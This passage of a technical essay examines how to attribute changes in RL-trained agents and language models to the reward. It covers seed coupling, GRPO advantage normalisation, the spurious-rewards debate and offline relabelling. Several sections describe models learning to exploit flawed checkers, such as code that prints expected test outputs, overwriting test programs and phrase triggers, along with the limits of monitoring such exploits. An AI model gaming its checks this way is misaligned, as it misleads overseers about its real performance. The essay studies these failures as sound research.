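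A more important limit in practice is that the theorem does not cover states that neither policy reaches. Two agents could behave identically on every CoinRun training level, generate the same data, and still act differently once the testers move the coin. A difference that appears only in unfamiliar situations therefore does not prove that the training data differed.

The theorem's other limit is that it compares distributions, while experimenters have samples. Two batches from one policy will usually differ by chance, and two slightly different policies can produce batches that look alike, so similar logs are weak evidence that the policies are the same. For example, if one agent picks an action 50% of the time in some state and the other picks it 51% of the time, each has to visit that state about 20,000 times before the true difference is twice the standard error of the estimated difference.

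### Why equal random seeds stop helping

Giving both runs the same random seed seems a natural way to keep them together. It works until the policies differ.

In the two-room example, the program can choose a direction by drawing a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and going right if $u<p$, where $p$ is the probability of going right. After the first update, $u$ falls between the two runs' values of $p$ in about 12% of episodes, so the same draw sends one agent right and the other left. If each program takes all its draws from a single sequence of random numbers, the agent on the right uses the next number to choose between honesty and the shortcut, while the agent on the left has finished its episode and uses that number for the next one. Every later draw then serves a different purpose in the two runs.

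A separate sequence for each episode and time step would fix this misalignment. It would not recover the 12%, and it cannot make two agents' draws comparable when one agent is in a room the other never entered.

Gumbel sampling is the best-known way for two language models to share randomness when choosing tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token $i$ gets a random number $u_i$ that both models use, and each model picks the token with the smallest $-\ln(u_i)/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability it gives that token. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the models' next-token distributions, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of tokens. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) shows that the models then pick the same token with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)$.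 No method can raise this probability above $1-\varepsilon$.

A response contains many tokens, so small chances of disagreement at each token add up. An argument in *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) implies that if the distance never exceeds $\varepsilon$, two responses agree for $L$ tokens with probability at least $\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\right)^L$. If the distance is exactly 1% at every token and the program draws fresh noise for each one, the probability is also at most $0.99^L$. Two 100-token responses then have between a 14% and 37% chance of being identical. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is below 1 in 20,000.

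After the two responses first differ, shared noise helps less because it is tied to positions in the text. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) found that reusing noise makes two responses more alike at the same position but not across positions, so one extra word early on can shift the words after it to positions with different noise. Shared noise is useful for comparing models that are already similar. A proof in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) about the covariance of two models' scores assumes that the models give nearly the same log-probabilities to each token, which may not hold after long training with different rewards.

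Using equal seeds is still useful because it removes differences in the starting weights and the first batch, but it doesn't justify attributing a later difference to the reward. To measure how far runs drift apart by chance, researchers need several runs with the same reward and starting weights but different sampling seeds. The difference between runs with different rewards has to be large compared with that spread.

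### Exploits that one run happens to find

Chance matters most when the behaviour in question is rare at first. Suppose that a flawed reward pays for some exploit, such as code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, and that the untrained model produces it once in 100,000 responses. A run of 100 updates with 1,024 responses each samples 102,400 responses. If the rate stays constant until the exploit first appears, the probability of never sampling it is

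$$(1-10^{-5})^{102{,}400}\approx 0.36.$$

So in 36% of runs the policy never finds the exploit, and the flawed reward looks harmless. If two runs with this same reward sample independently, exactly one finds the exploit in 46% of cases. Someone who had changed the reward in one of them could easily attribute the difference to the new reward. With three independent runs, the chance that all of them miss the exploit falls to about 5%.

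Assuming a constant rate is convenient but unrealistic. Training changes the rate even before the exploit has earned any reward, because the model is learning other things that make the exploit more or less likely. If the average rate over the run were ten times lower, 90% of runs would never sample the exploit, while almost every run would if the rate were ten times higher. A new reward can therefore prevent an exploit without penalising it, by leading the model towards responses that rarely give rise to the exploit.

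Once a model has found an exploit, it may produce more of them for itself to learn from. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this for models that an automatic checker rewards, when the checker accepts some wrong answers. Let $q$ be the share of wrong answers among those that the checker accepts. They show that $q$ grows exactly when

$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)^{\top}(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0,$$

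where $\bar s_H$, $\bar s_G$ and $\bar s_N$ are the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of accepted wrong answers, correct answers and rejected answers. The first term is positive if learning to be correct rather than rejected also happens to push the model towards the exploit. It can be negative, and then it may stop the exploit from spreading. The second term is never negative and is proportional to $q$, so, other things equal, the more of its reward a model gets from exploits, the harder training pushes it towards them.

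This analysis uses exact gradients, to which every possible answer contributes in proportion to its probability. A real run learns only from the answers it samples. An exploit with probability 1 in 100,000 is absent from most batches, but when it is sampled, it counts as a whole response. The feedback that Moya and colleagues describe can therefore start early in one run, late in another, and not at all in a third.

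### Fixed prompts and changing responses

Many language models train on single-turn tasks, in which the model gets a prompt, writes one response and receives a reward. The prompts come from a fixed list, and both runs can go through it in the same order. Their training data can still differ because it includes the responses, which each run samples from its own model.

Two on-policy runs share only their prompts. A language model writes one token at a time, and the state in which it chooses the next token is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, called the prefix. Different policies write different prefixes. Each prefix contains every token that led to it, so the possible responses to a prompt form a tree. *Provably Efficient Long-Horizon Exploration in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) proves that on a tree only one policy produces a given distribution over states, which is not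 true in general. Therefore, if two single-turn language models reach every prefix with the same frequency, they have the same next-token probabilities at every prefix they reach.

One can also treat the whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a single action. The states are then the prompts, whose distribution is fixed. But the responses still depend on the policy, because the gradient weights each one by $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability that the current model writes it. In multi-turn tasks, the inputs change too, since what a user or a tool returns depends on what the model wrote before.

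Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, brings in a further complication. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm calculates each response's advantage from the rewards within that group alone, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, explain. In the usual version, if the rewards of the $G$ responses in a group have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a response with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

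$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

If a group of four responses has rewards (1, 0, 0, 0), the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the advantages are (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). If a new reward function also accepts the second response, the rewards become (1, 1, 0, 0) and the advantages become (1, 1, −1, −1). Changing the reward for one response therefore changes all four advantages. Training now reinforces the first response 42% less strongly and discourages the last two 73% more strongly, although their rewards did not change.

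So even when two learners share a batch, comparing their updates mixes the incentive for the second response with a change in the size of the updates for every other response in the group. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation doesn't solve this, because the mean still changes. One way to separate the two effects is to calculate both sets of advantages with the mean and standard deviation from the original reward. The new advantages are then (1.73, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58), and only the second one changes. Any other difference in the real update comes from the normalisation.

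The normalisation also cancels some large changes in reward. For example, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. If all the responses in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so two runs with the same list of prompts may learn from different parts of it. A lone success among failures, such as a rare exploit, gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 in a group of 4 and 3.87 in a group of 16.

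### What to log, and how to compare one update

Researchers who plan paired runs can learn a good deal about how the data diverged if they store every state, action and action probability, and score every batch with both rewards, whichever one the run is using.

In a small environment, researchers can measure visitation by tabulating how often the agent took each action in each state. In a large one, they have to count coarser things, such as rooms entered, response lengths, tools used or types of solution. They should choose these categories before looking at the results, and include the situations in which they will later test the agents.

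Researchers need to count exploits at each update, and they cannot get this count from the training reward. Moya and colleagues prove that the record of prompts, responses and checker verdicts has the same distribution whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so no monitor can detect the wrong ones from this record alone. Researchers have to audit a sample of accepted responses or use a separate test for correctness. Audits are likely to miss rare exploits. Even if 300 random audits find none, the rate could still be up to about 1%. If an exploit becomes frequent late in training, researchers who have kept the responses can search back for its first appearance and check whether the other run ever sampled it.

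To measure policy divergence, one can give both models the same states and compare their action probabilities. The states should come from both runs, because an agent's data contain few examples of what it has stopped doing. A comparison on one run's data can therefore miss a large disagreement in states that are rare in that data.

With these records, one can find the first update at which the two rewards would have changed the parameters differently. The comparison should use advantages, since different rewards can give equal advantages under GRPO. Before that update, runs with equal seeds and reproducible software are identical, so they provide no evidence about the rewards. The samples on which the advantages first differ are worth reading in full, because the data begin to separate there.

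Researchers can then measure the reward's own contribution directly by generating one batch from one checkpoint and calculating two gradients on it, one for each reward. The checkpoint's policy produced the data, so both gradients are on-policy and need no correction. The difference between them estimates the middle bracket of the decomposition for a single gradient step, and sharing the batch removes some of the sampling noise.

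A difference between two gradients with billions of entries is hard to interpret, so it helps to ask what it does to a particular behaviour. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, provide a suitable tool. To trace why an agent came to take action $a$ in state $s$, they multiply the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ by the gradient from each training record in the latest batch. The same product works for comparing rewards. If $g_r$ and $g_{r'}$ are the two gradients and $\alpha$ is the step size, then

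$$\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\cdot(g_{r'}-g_r)$$

is approximately how much more the new reward raises the log-probability of the behaviour in one small step. Researchers can also break the sum down by record to see which samples are responsible.

Methods such as PPO usually calculate advantages using a learned estimate of future reward. If the researchers replace the rewards in a batch but keep the estimator trained on the old ones, the new advantages will be wrong. Hu and colleagues found that the records that most harmed learning tended to have inaccurate advantages, often with the wrong sign. The comparison therefore needs an estimator for each reward, or returns calculated directly from the recorded rewards. PPO also takes several gradient steps on each batch, so the comparison is worth repeating with a complete update.

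The one-update test cannot detect effects of the new reward that come through later data. In the two-room example, it would find no difference in the incentive to be honest at any checkpoint from either run. It also misses any exploit that is absent from the batch. Even for samples in the batch, the immediate effect can be the opposite of the longer-term one. In a simulated moon-landing task, Liu and colleagues found samples that looked harmful over a short horizon but helped the agent after more rounds of training. Hu and colleagues limit their method to a single round for a related reason, warning that errors from ignoring the data channel may compound exponentially over rounds.

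## Reading an on-policy comparison: random rewards in language models

Researchers who run a comparison can log its data and compare gradients, but someone reading the published version usually has only the final scores to judge whether the reward caused the difference. In *Spurious Rewards*, a good test case, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same language model with five different rewards. One reward was decided by a coin toss, and it worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers.

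### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already trained for mathematics, and trained it further using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. At every step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 64 problems, and GRPO compared the responses to the same problem. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The researchers tested it again after 300 steps.

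| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the most common of 64 answers from the original model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | Matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any response, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Any response with something in the answer box | 13.8 |

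The coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so at least 20 points of improvement can come from something other than the reward's information about the answers. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the "incorrect label" reward with that run's full gain of 24.1 points over the starting score. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points to the starting score, but only 7.7 points more than the random reward did. With 500 test problems, a difference of this size has a standard error of about 2.7 points, before counting the variation between seeds, so the 2.0-point difference between correct answers and majority vote means little.

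The incorrect-label run isn't a clean comparison either, because the researchers changed the training problems as well as the reward. They kept only the problems on which the majority vote was wrong.

They then repeated the experiment on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward that wasn't random. Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 models gained little from the spurious rewards and sometimes got worse. The OLMo2 models improved significantly only when correct answers earned the reward. The total effect of replacing correct rewards with random ones therefore depends heavily on the starting model.

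Random rewards with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 also produced gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups contain a rewarded response, or roughly one group per step, and the other groups have no effect on the model. With probability 0, the model did not improve, as expected.

### Clipping and the model's old habits

On average, random rewards shouldn't teach a model anything, because a response's advantage is unrelated to its content and averages zero, which makes the average policy gradient zero. Shao and colleagues suspected that random rewards had an effect because of clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO to keep updates small. They left the exact mechanism to future work in their 2025 paper, but offered clipping as the explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision.

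GRPO divides the 1,024 responses from each step into eight batches and makes an update for each. By the second update, the policy already differs from the one that wrote the responses. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. GRPO ignores a positive advantage once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2, and a negative one once $\rho$ falls below 0.8. With random rewards, positive and negative advantages cancel on average between these limits. Outside them, only one kind is left, so the average push on the token is

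$$\mu\cdot\begin{cases}+\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho<0.8\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if }0.8\le\rho\le1.2\\ -\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho>1.2\end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is positive. A token with probability 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. A token with probability 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never pushes it back down. This asymmetry favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

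Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem, although it cannot run the code and must predict the output. Shao and colleagues found Python in 65% of its MATH-500 responses before training. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without were right 28% of the time. (The paper gives other figures for responses without code elsewhere, but only 28% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points to overall accuracy, roughly half of the gain.

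The researchers got more direct evidence that the Python habit matters by making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python". Accuracy rose by 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fell by 21.6 points for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. In another experiment, they withheld the reward from any response containing Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as expected if Python use explained the gain. But the incorrect-label reward still helped as much as before on MATH-500, so Python use can't explain all the gains.

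The evidence for clipping itself is weaker. Shao and colleagues removed it in three ways, by switching it off in the code and by changing either of two batch sizes so that each set of responses led to only one update. None of these reliably improved on the original model. However, the batch-size changes also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight, which alone could explain why accuracy stayed flat in those runs. With clipping switched off in the code, results varied widely between seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy.

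### Had the model seen the test?

Random rewards might also help the model recall answers it had memorised. Wu and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which has newer problems, Qwen completed none of the texts word for word and answered 2.0% correctly. Many of the MATH-500 problems were therefore very likely in Qwen's earlier training data.

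Wu and colleagues tested whether memory explains the gain from random rewards by generating random arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. They used 700 for training and 300 for testing. Exact answers were too rare for a reward of 1 or 0 to work, so the reward depended on how close the answer was to the correct value. On expressions with five or ten steps, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly destroyed performance.

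This supports the contamination explanation, but the arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in problem type, training data and reward as well as novelty. Habits that help on word problems may be useless for long sums, whether or not the model has memorised anything.

A better comparison tests the same trained models on older and newer problems. Shao and colleagues did this with two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and rewards for correct answers raised it by 15.3. The 2025 problems are newer than any of the models. On these, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Wu and colleagues' completion test fits this pattern: given 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. However,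 each year has only 30 problems, and the two years may differ in difficulty.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the network and links a switch from reasoning to memorisation to particular layers. It tests questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and treats them as leaked. That selection assumes part of the conclusion, because a model that had only learned to write more Python would also get some questions right for the first time.

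A simpler problem is that the prompt format can lower the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the usual chat format badly lowers the accuracy of the original Qwen models. Without it, the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well as the version trained with RLVR, so much of the apparent gain comes from the model getting used to the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the coin-toss experiments, reports that a meaningless prompt can raise the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% with no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training.

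A low starting score inflates the gain from every reward by the same amount. It therefore overstates the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points but doesn't change the 7.7-point difference between the two runs. Comparing paired runs cancels this error, while a before-and-after comparison would include it.

### The dispute over clipping

If clipping or some other feature of GRPO produces the gain, an algorithm without that feature should not change accuracy under random rewards. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four algorithms. RLOO estimates the true policy gradient by comparing each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. REBEL fits the change in the policy to differences in reward. Both left performance unchanged under random rewards and improved it under correct ones. PPO and GRPO, which use clipping, could raise or lower performance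 considerably under random rewards. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another.

Without the runs with correct rewards, the flat results might only mean that RLOO and REBEL had barely trained the model. Oertell and colleagues also ran a test without language, in which the choice was between two actions that had the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not.

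Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reached the opposite conclusion, that clipping provides no meaningful signal. They matched Shao and colleagues' settings except for the prompt, which told the model to put its final answer in a box, and ran random-reward training several times with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated from this that the main term in the update was typically at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping.

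The calculation is less conclusive than it looks because it compares only the typical sizes of the two terms. Under random rewards, the main term points in a different direction at each update, so if it has size 17, its sum after $n$ updates is about $17\sqrt{n}$. A correction of size 1 that always pointed in the same direction would sum to $n$, which exceeds $17\sqrt{n}$ after about 290 updates. Shao and colleagues' runs had 2,400 updates. The real correction is surely less consistent than this, so the arithmetic doesn't show that clipping caused the gain, but it does show that one cannot dismiss a bias just because it is small in each update.

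The training runs are harder to dismiss, and they show that at least some of the gains under random rewards don't need clipping. This agrees with Shao and colleagues, who saw gains in some lucky seeds without clipping. Chen and colleagues also found that the model's responses clearly became less varied during training with clipping and more varied without it. Accuracy could rise in either case.

Chen and colleagues propose, as an alternative to clipping, that strong models suffer less from wrong rewards. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. With accurate rewards, the rewards of the correct responses would exceed the group average by $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ in total. Chen and colleagues prove that assigning rewards by coin toss reduces this total by exactly the same amount on average, leaving an average of zero. For a group of 16, the loss is 4 if half the responses are correct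 and 1.75 if 14 are. The smaller loss may explain why strong models fluctuate less under random rewards, but it doesn't explain why they would improve.

Chen and colleagues also found that random rewards helped a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, as well as the larger QwQ-32B, while a small Qwen2.5-Math model did not make similar gains. These results count against the idea that only Qwen2.5-Math benefits. They are weaker evidence about contamination, because the paper describes the Llama model as contaminated on MATH-500 in one place and as uncontaminated in another.

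The two groups that tested other algorithms and other clipping settings can't easily settle their differences by comparing scores. Chen and colleagues point out that Oertell and colleagues used one-fifth the learning rate, half the batch size, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. All three groups also report large variation between seeds, so an average gain, a lucky run and a dependable effect of the algorithm can look the same in a single training curve.

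### Which explanations involve the model's own samples

The clipping explanation depends on the samples, because clipping acts on tokens that the model has written. If clipping makes a habit more common, the next batch contains more of it. Chance can have a similar effect, though in no particular direction, when the coin toss happens to reward a few responses that share some feature.

Memorised answers are different because they were in the network before the first sample. They make the test score a poor measure of reasoning, whatever happened in training. But Wu and colleagues still have to explain how training brings the answers out, and they suggest clipping, which would favour memorised answers because the model already gives them a high probability. Contamination and clipping are therefore compatible. In this form, the contamination explanation also depends partly on the samples, whereas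 the effect of the chat format on the starting score does not.

The incorrect labels may work even on a fixed set of responses. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so they reward reasoning that is mostly sound. The labels also reward the model for giving an answer that the checker can read. Neither effect requires new data from the model.

The 7.7-point gap between correct and random rewards is a total effect. The share of responses with Python kept rising under random rewards, but under correct rewards it rose sharply at first and then gradually fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. Later in training, the two runs were therefore learning from different kinds of solution, so the gap doesn't measure how much more the model would have learned from correct rewards than from random ones on the same responses.

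### When a model exploits a flawed reward

Many real rewards have flaws that a model can exploit, but a coin toss does not, because nothing in a response changes the chance of a reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers used for RLVR and conclude that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

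For random errors there is a simple theory. Let $\rho^+$ be the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers, $\rho^-$ the rate at which it rejects correct ones, and $r^*$ the intended reward. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*.$$

GRPO subtracts the group average, so only the factor $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ guides learning, apart from an effect of dividing by the standard deviation. A fair coin toss has $J=0$, so the theory predicts no learning. Experiments on code led by Rad agree with this, as do experiments led by Lv, in which flipping the rewards for half of the questions stopped learning. The gain that Shao and colleagues saw is an exception to the theory and should not be taken as a general property of random rewards.

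The damage from checker errors that a model can trigger depends much more on the starting policy. In arithmetic tasks, Egashira and colleagues deliberately made a checker accept wrong answers that contained a certain word or phrase. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage tracked the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it brought. Accuracy was 0.6% when the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python", 64.3% when it accepted those beginning with "Certainly", and 85.6% when it was accurate. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

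By this rule, the same flawed reward could be disastrous for one model and harmless for another that rarely produces the trigger. A model that already solves nearly every training problem may also be protected, because an exploit then earns no more reward than an honest answer, and GRPO does little to make the exploit more common. That protection might disappear as soon as the problems get harder.

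Developers can also change the starting policy by training a model on demonstrations first. Experiments led by Khalifa used a test program that the model could overwrite. Gupta and Joshi report hacking in two of the six cases where demonstrations had prepared the model for it, and in two of eight with reinforcement learning alone. These are too few cases to show that preparation makes hacking more likely. Hacking was more severe in the prepared cases, where performance on the intended task collapsed, than in the others, where it only stopped improving. Gupta and Joshi's table gives no result for the same models with a test program they could not overwrite, so it doesn't show how much of the failure came from the model's ability to overwrite the program.

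Several other experiments in the review do include a run with an accurate or repaired reward. The table below shows results from the groups led by Lv, Xu, Rad and Egashira. Each group used its own test, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Flaw in the reward | Score with the flaw | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped rewards for 40% of questions | 72.02 | 75.85 |
| Checker rejects some correct answers | 51.82 | 54.46 |
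| Random errors in unit tests, mostly rejecting correct code | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Random errors in unit tests, mostly accepting wrong code | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| Checker accepts wrong answers containing "python" | 0.6 | 85.6 |

In all five rows, the intended reward gave a better result, but the difference ranges from under 3 points to 85. All five differences are total effects.

Even a reward with an exploitable flaw doesn't always make training collapse. In experiments led by Li that used a language model as the judge, 5 of 10 seeds collapsed on mathematics problems, most of them into empty responses that the judge accepted.

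Moya and colleagues trained a language model with a flawed checker until its reward rose while its correctness fell. Adding feedback from audits of some accepted responses reversed the trend. This shows that information about correctness can repair a run in progress, but adding it midway isn't a substitute for a paired run that uses the intended reward from the beginning.

### What to ask of a published comparison

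A study that credits a reward with an improvement should include a run with random rewards. The easiest version assigns rewards by coin toss. A closer match shuffles the real rewards among the responses to each problem. This keeps the same rewards, and so the same set of advantages, in every group, but breaks their connection with the content of the responses. If the shuffled run does as well as the real one, the content of the reward made no measurable difference. Both versions need several seeds.

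The study should also include a second model family, preferably one without the behaviours that might explain the result. When Shao and colleagues retested two published methods that use little or no supervision, both worked consistently on Qwen models but often gave no gain on others. Averaging over families would hide this difference, so it is more useful to report each family separately, along with how often its model shows those behaviours before reinforcement learning.

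The test should contain problems that the models cannot have seen but that resemble the original test as closely as possible. Problems from a later year of the same competition are better than a new kind of task. Researchers can check whether the original model has memorised a problem by giving it the first part of the text and asking it to complete the rest. They should also report the original model's score with its best simple prompt, so that readers can tell learning from a change of format.

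Finally, readers need to know what each model wrote during training. The Python counts showed which habit was growing and suggested experiments that could encourage or prevent it. Final scores alone would not have shown that the runs with correct and random rewards had moved towards different kinds of solution. A study should publish such counts for every run, or preferably the responses themselves, since the first readers may not know which habit to count.

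## Training both rewards on one fixed dataset

The simplest way to keep the rewards from influencing the training data is to collect the data before using either reward. Two agents then train on the same dataset, each with its own reward, and neither collects more data. The difference between the trained agents is the fixed-data effect at that dataset, or, in the earlier notation, the controlled direct effect at $d$.

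### Collect, relabel, learn

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, turned this idea into a procedure called ExORL, short for exploratory data for offline RL. They wanted one dataset to serve many tasks and were not trying to establish what a reward causes, but a paired comparison needs the same steps:

1. Collect. A program explores the environment without any task reward and stores each transition as a state, an action and the next state.
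2. Relabel. For each reward function $r$, the researchers calculate $r(s,a)$ for every stored transition and add it to a copy of the dataset.
3. Learn. The same offline algorithm trains on each copy, with no further access to the environment.
4. Evaluate. The researchers run each finished agent in the environment.

In the last step of a paired comparison, both agents should take the same test. Scoring each agent by its own reward would only show how well it learned to maximize that reward.

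Relabelling requires a record of everything the rewards depend on. In the simulated hopper task, for example, a one-legged robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Its stored positions and motor commands are enough to calculate its reward if these terms were weighted differently. If a reward comes from human judgement, people have to judge the stored behaviour again.

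Yarats and colleagues tried nine methods of collecting data without a task reward. One took random actions, and the other eight gave the explorer an internal reward. Three of these rewarded it for reaching situations that a predictive model got wrong, two for covering more of the state space, and three for learning a varied set of skills. None of these internal rewards was designed to favour one task over another. Each method gathered a million transitions, or 1,000 episodes, in each of several simulated environments.

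The researchers then trained five algorithms on the relabelled data. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions and ignores the reward. TD3 is an ordinary off-policy algorithm with no protection against gaps in the data. The other three have such protection. CRR copies only the recorded actions that look better than average, TD3+BC penalises departures from the recorded actions, and CQL lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions. Each agent trained for 500,000 updates, with ten seeds per condition.

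In one experiment, each explorer collected a single dataset with Walker, a two-legged robot, and the researchers relabelled copies of it with rewards for standing, walking and running. The best agents nearly solved standing and walking, and made clear progress on running. This is good evidence that the reward made a difference, since a learner that ignored it would have learned the same behaviour from all three copies.

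Yarats and colleagues also compared the exploratory data with data an agent had gathered while learning to stand. Averaged over standing, walking, running and flipping, TD3 did 106% better with the exploratory data. Part of this gain is specific to TD3, which performs poorly on narrow data. TD3+BC did better than TD3 on the standing agent's data, but it also failed to learn the other tasks from that data. When a quarter of the data came from exploration and the rest from the task-directed agent, TD3 scored almost as well on new tasks as it did with exploratory data alone.

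More exploration does not always produce a better dataset. When a robot arm had to reach a target, random actions produced more useful data than any of the eight deliberate exploration methods, because those methods sent the arm outside its workspace. On a running task with a different robot, no dataset led to near-optimal performance, probably because exploration had produced too few fast gaits. In both cases, the dataset contained too little of the behaviour that the reward was meant to teach.

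### When one dataset can serve every reward

A dataset covers a policy well if it contains, often enough, the states and actions that the policy would reach. To make this exact, let $\rho_{\pi,h}(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$ of an episode, and let $\rho_{D,h}(s,a)$ be the same probability for the process that generated the dataset. The coverage ratio is

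$$C(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{\rho_{\pi,h}(s,a)}{\rho_{D,h}(s,a)},$$

where the maximum runs over everything the policy can reach. A small ratio means good coverage.

In the two-room example, the ratio for a policy that always goes right and acts honestly depends on the agent that collected the data. If that agent made both choices at random, a quarter of the episodes contain an honest act in the right-hand room, so the ratio is $1/0.25=4$. If it went right in only 1% of episodes and was honest in half of those, the ratio is 200. If it never went right, the ratio is infinite, and no offline algorithm could learn from the data that honesty earns a reward.

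A paired comparison needs the ratio to be low for the best policy under each reward. If it is low for one and high for the other, the learner with the high ratio is less likely to learn what its reward favours, even though both learners train on the same data.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for collecting data that suits every reward function with values between 0 and 1 per step. It applies to environments with a finite number $S$ of states and $A$ of actions, and episodes of $H$ steps. The algorithm defines one small task for each combination of a state and a time step, so 20 states and 10 steps give 200 tasks.

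For each task, the algorithm defines a reward that is 1 for being in state $s$ at step $h$ and 0 otherwise. The best policy under this reward is the one most likely to reach that state at that step. The algorithm runs EULER, an existing learning algorithm, on the task for a set number of episodes and stores every policy EULER used. It changes each stored policy to pick an action at random in state $s$ at step $h$, so every action can appear in the data. After finishing all the tasks, it repeatedly draws a stored policy at random, runs it for one episode, and adds the episode to the dataset.

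A reward comes in only at this point. A planning program estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each action led to each next state, then uses those estimates to compute a good policy for the reward. For a second reward, the program only has to repeat the policy calculation.

Some states are almost impossible to reach, and no dataset can contain many examples of them. Jin and colleagues therefore call a state significant at a given step if some policy reaches it with probability at least $\delta$. With enough practice, the algorithm very probably produces a dataset in which

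$$\frac{\rho_{\pi,h}(s,a)}{\rho_{D,h}(s,a)}\le 2SAH$$

for every policy, every action and every significant state. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound is 1,600. If the best route to some state succeeds half the time, at least one recorded episode in 3,200 should, on average, contain any given action there.

Ignoring the other states lowers the return by at most $SH^2\delta$. There are at most $SH$ combinations of state and step to ignore, any policy reaches each with probability below $\delta$, and the return from there is at most $H$. Jin and colleagues set $\delta=\varepsilon/(2SH^2)$, which limits the loss to $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in return that the experimenter will tolerate.

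This argument covers only expected return from the usual starting point, so it guarantees nothing when a tester places agents directly in a rare state to see whether they misbehave there. A near-optimal return also doesn't determine which behaviour an agent chooses when several earn the same reward, so two agents could both meet the guarantee and still differ in something the tester cares about.

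The number of exploratory episodes that suffices is at most a constant times

$$\frac{H^5S^2A\,\iota}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{S^4AH^7\iota^3}{\varepsilon},$$

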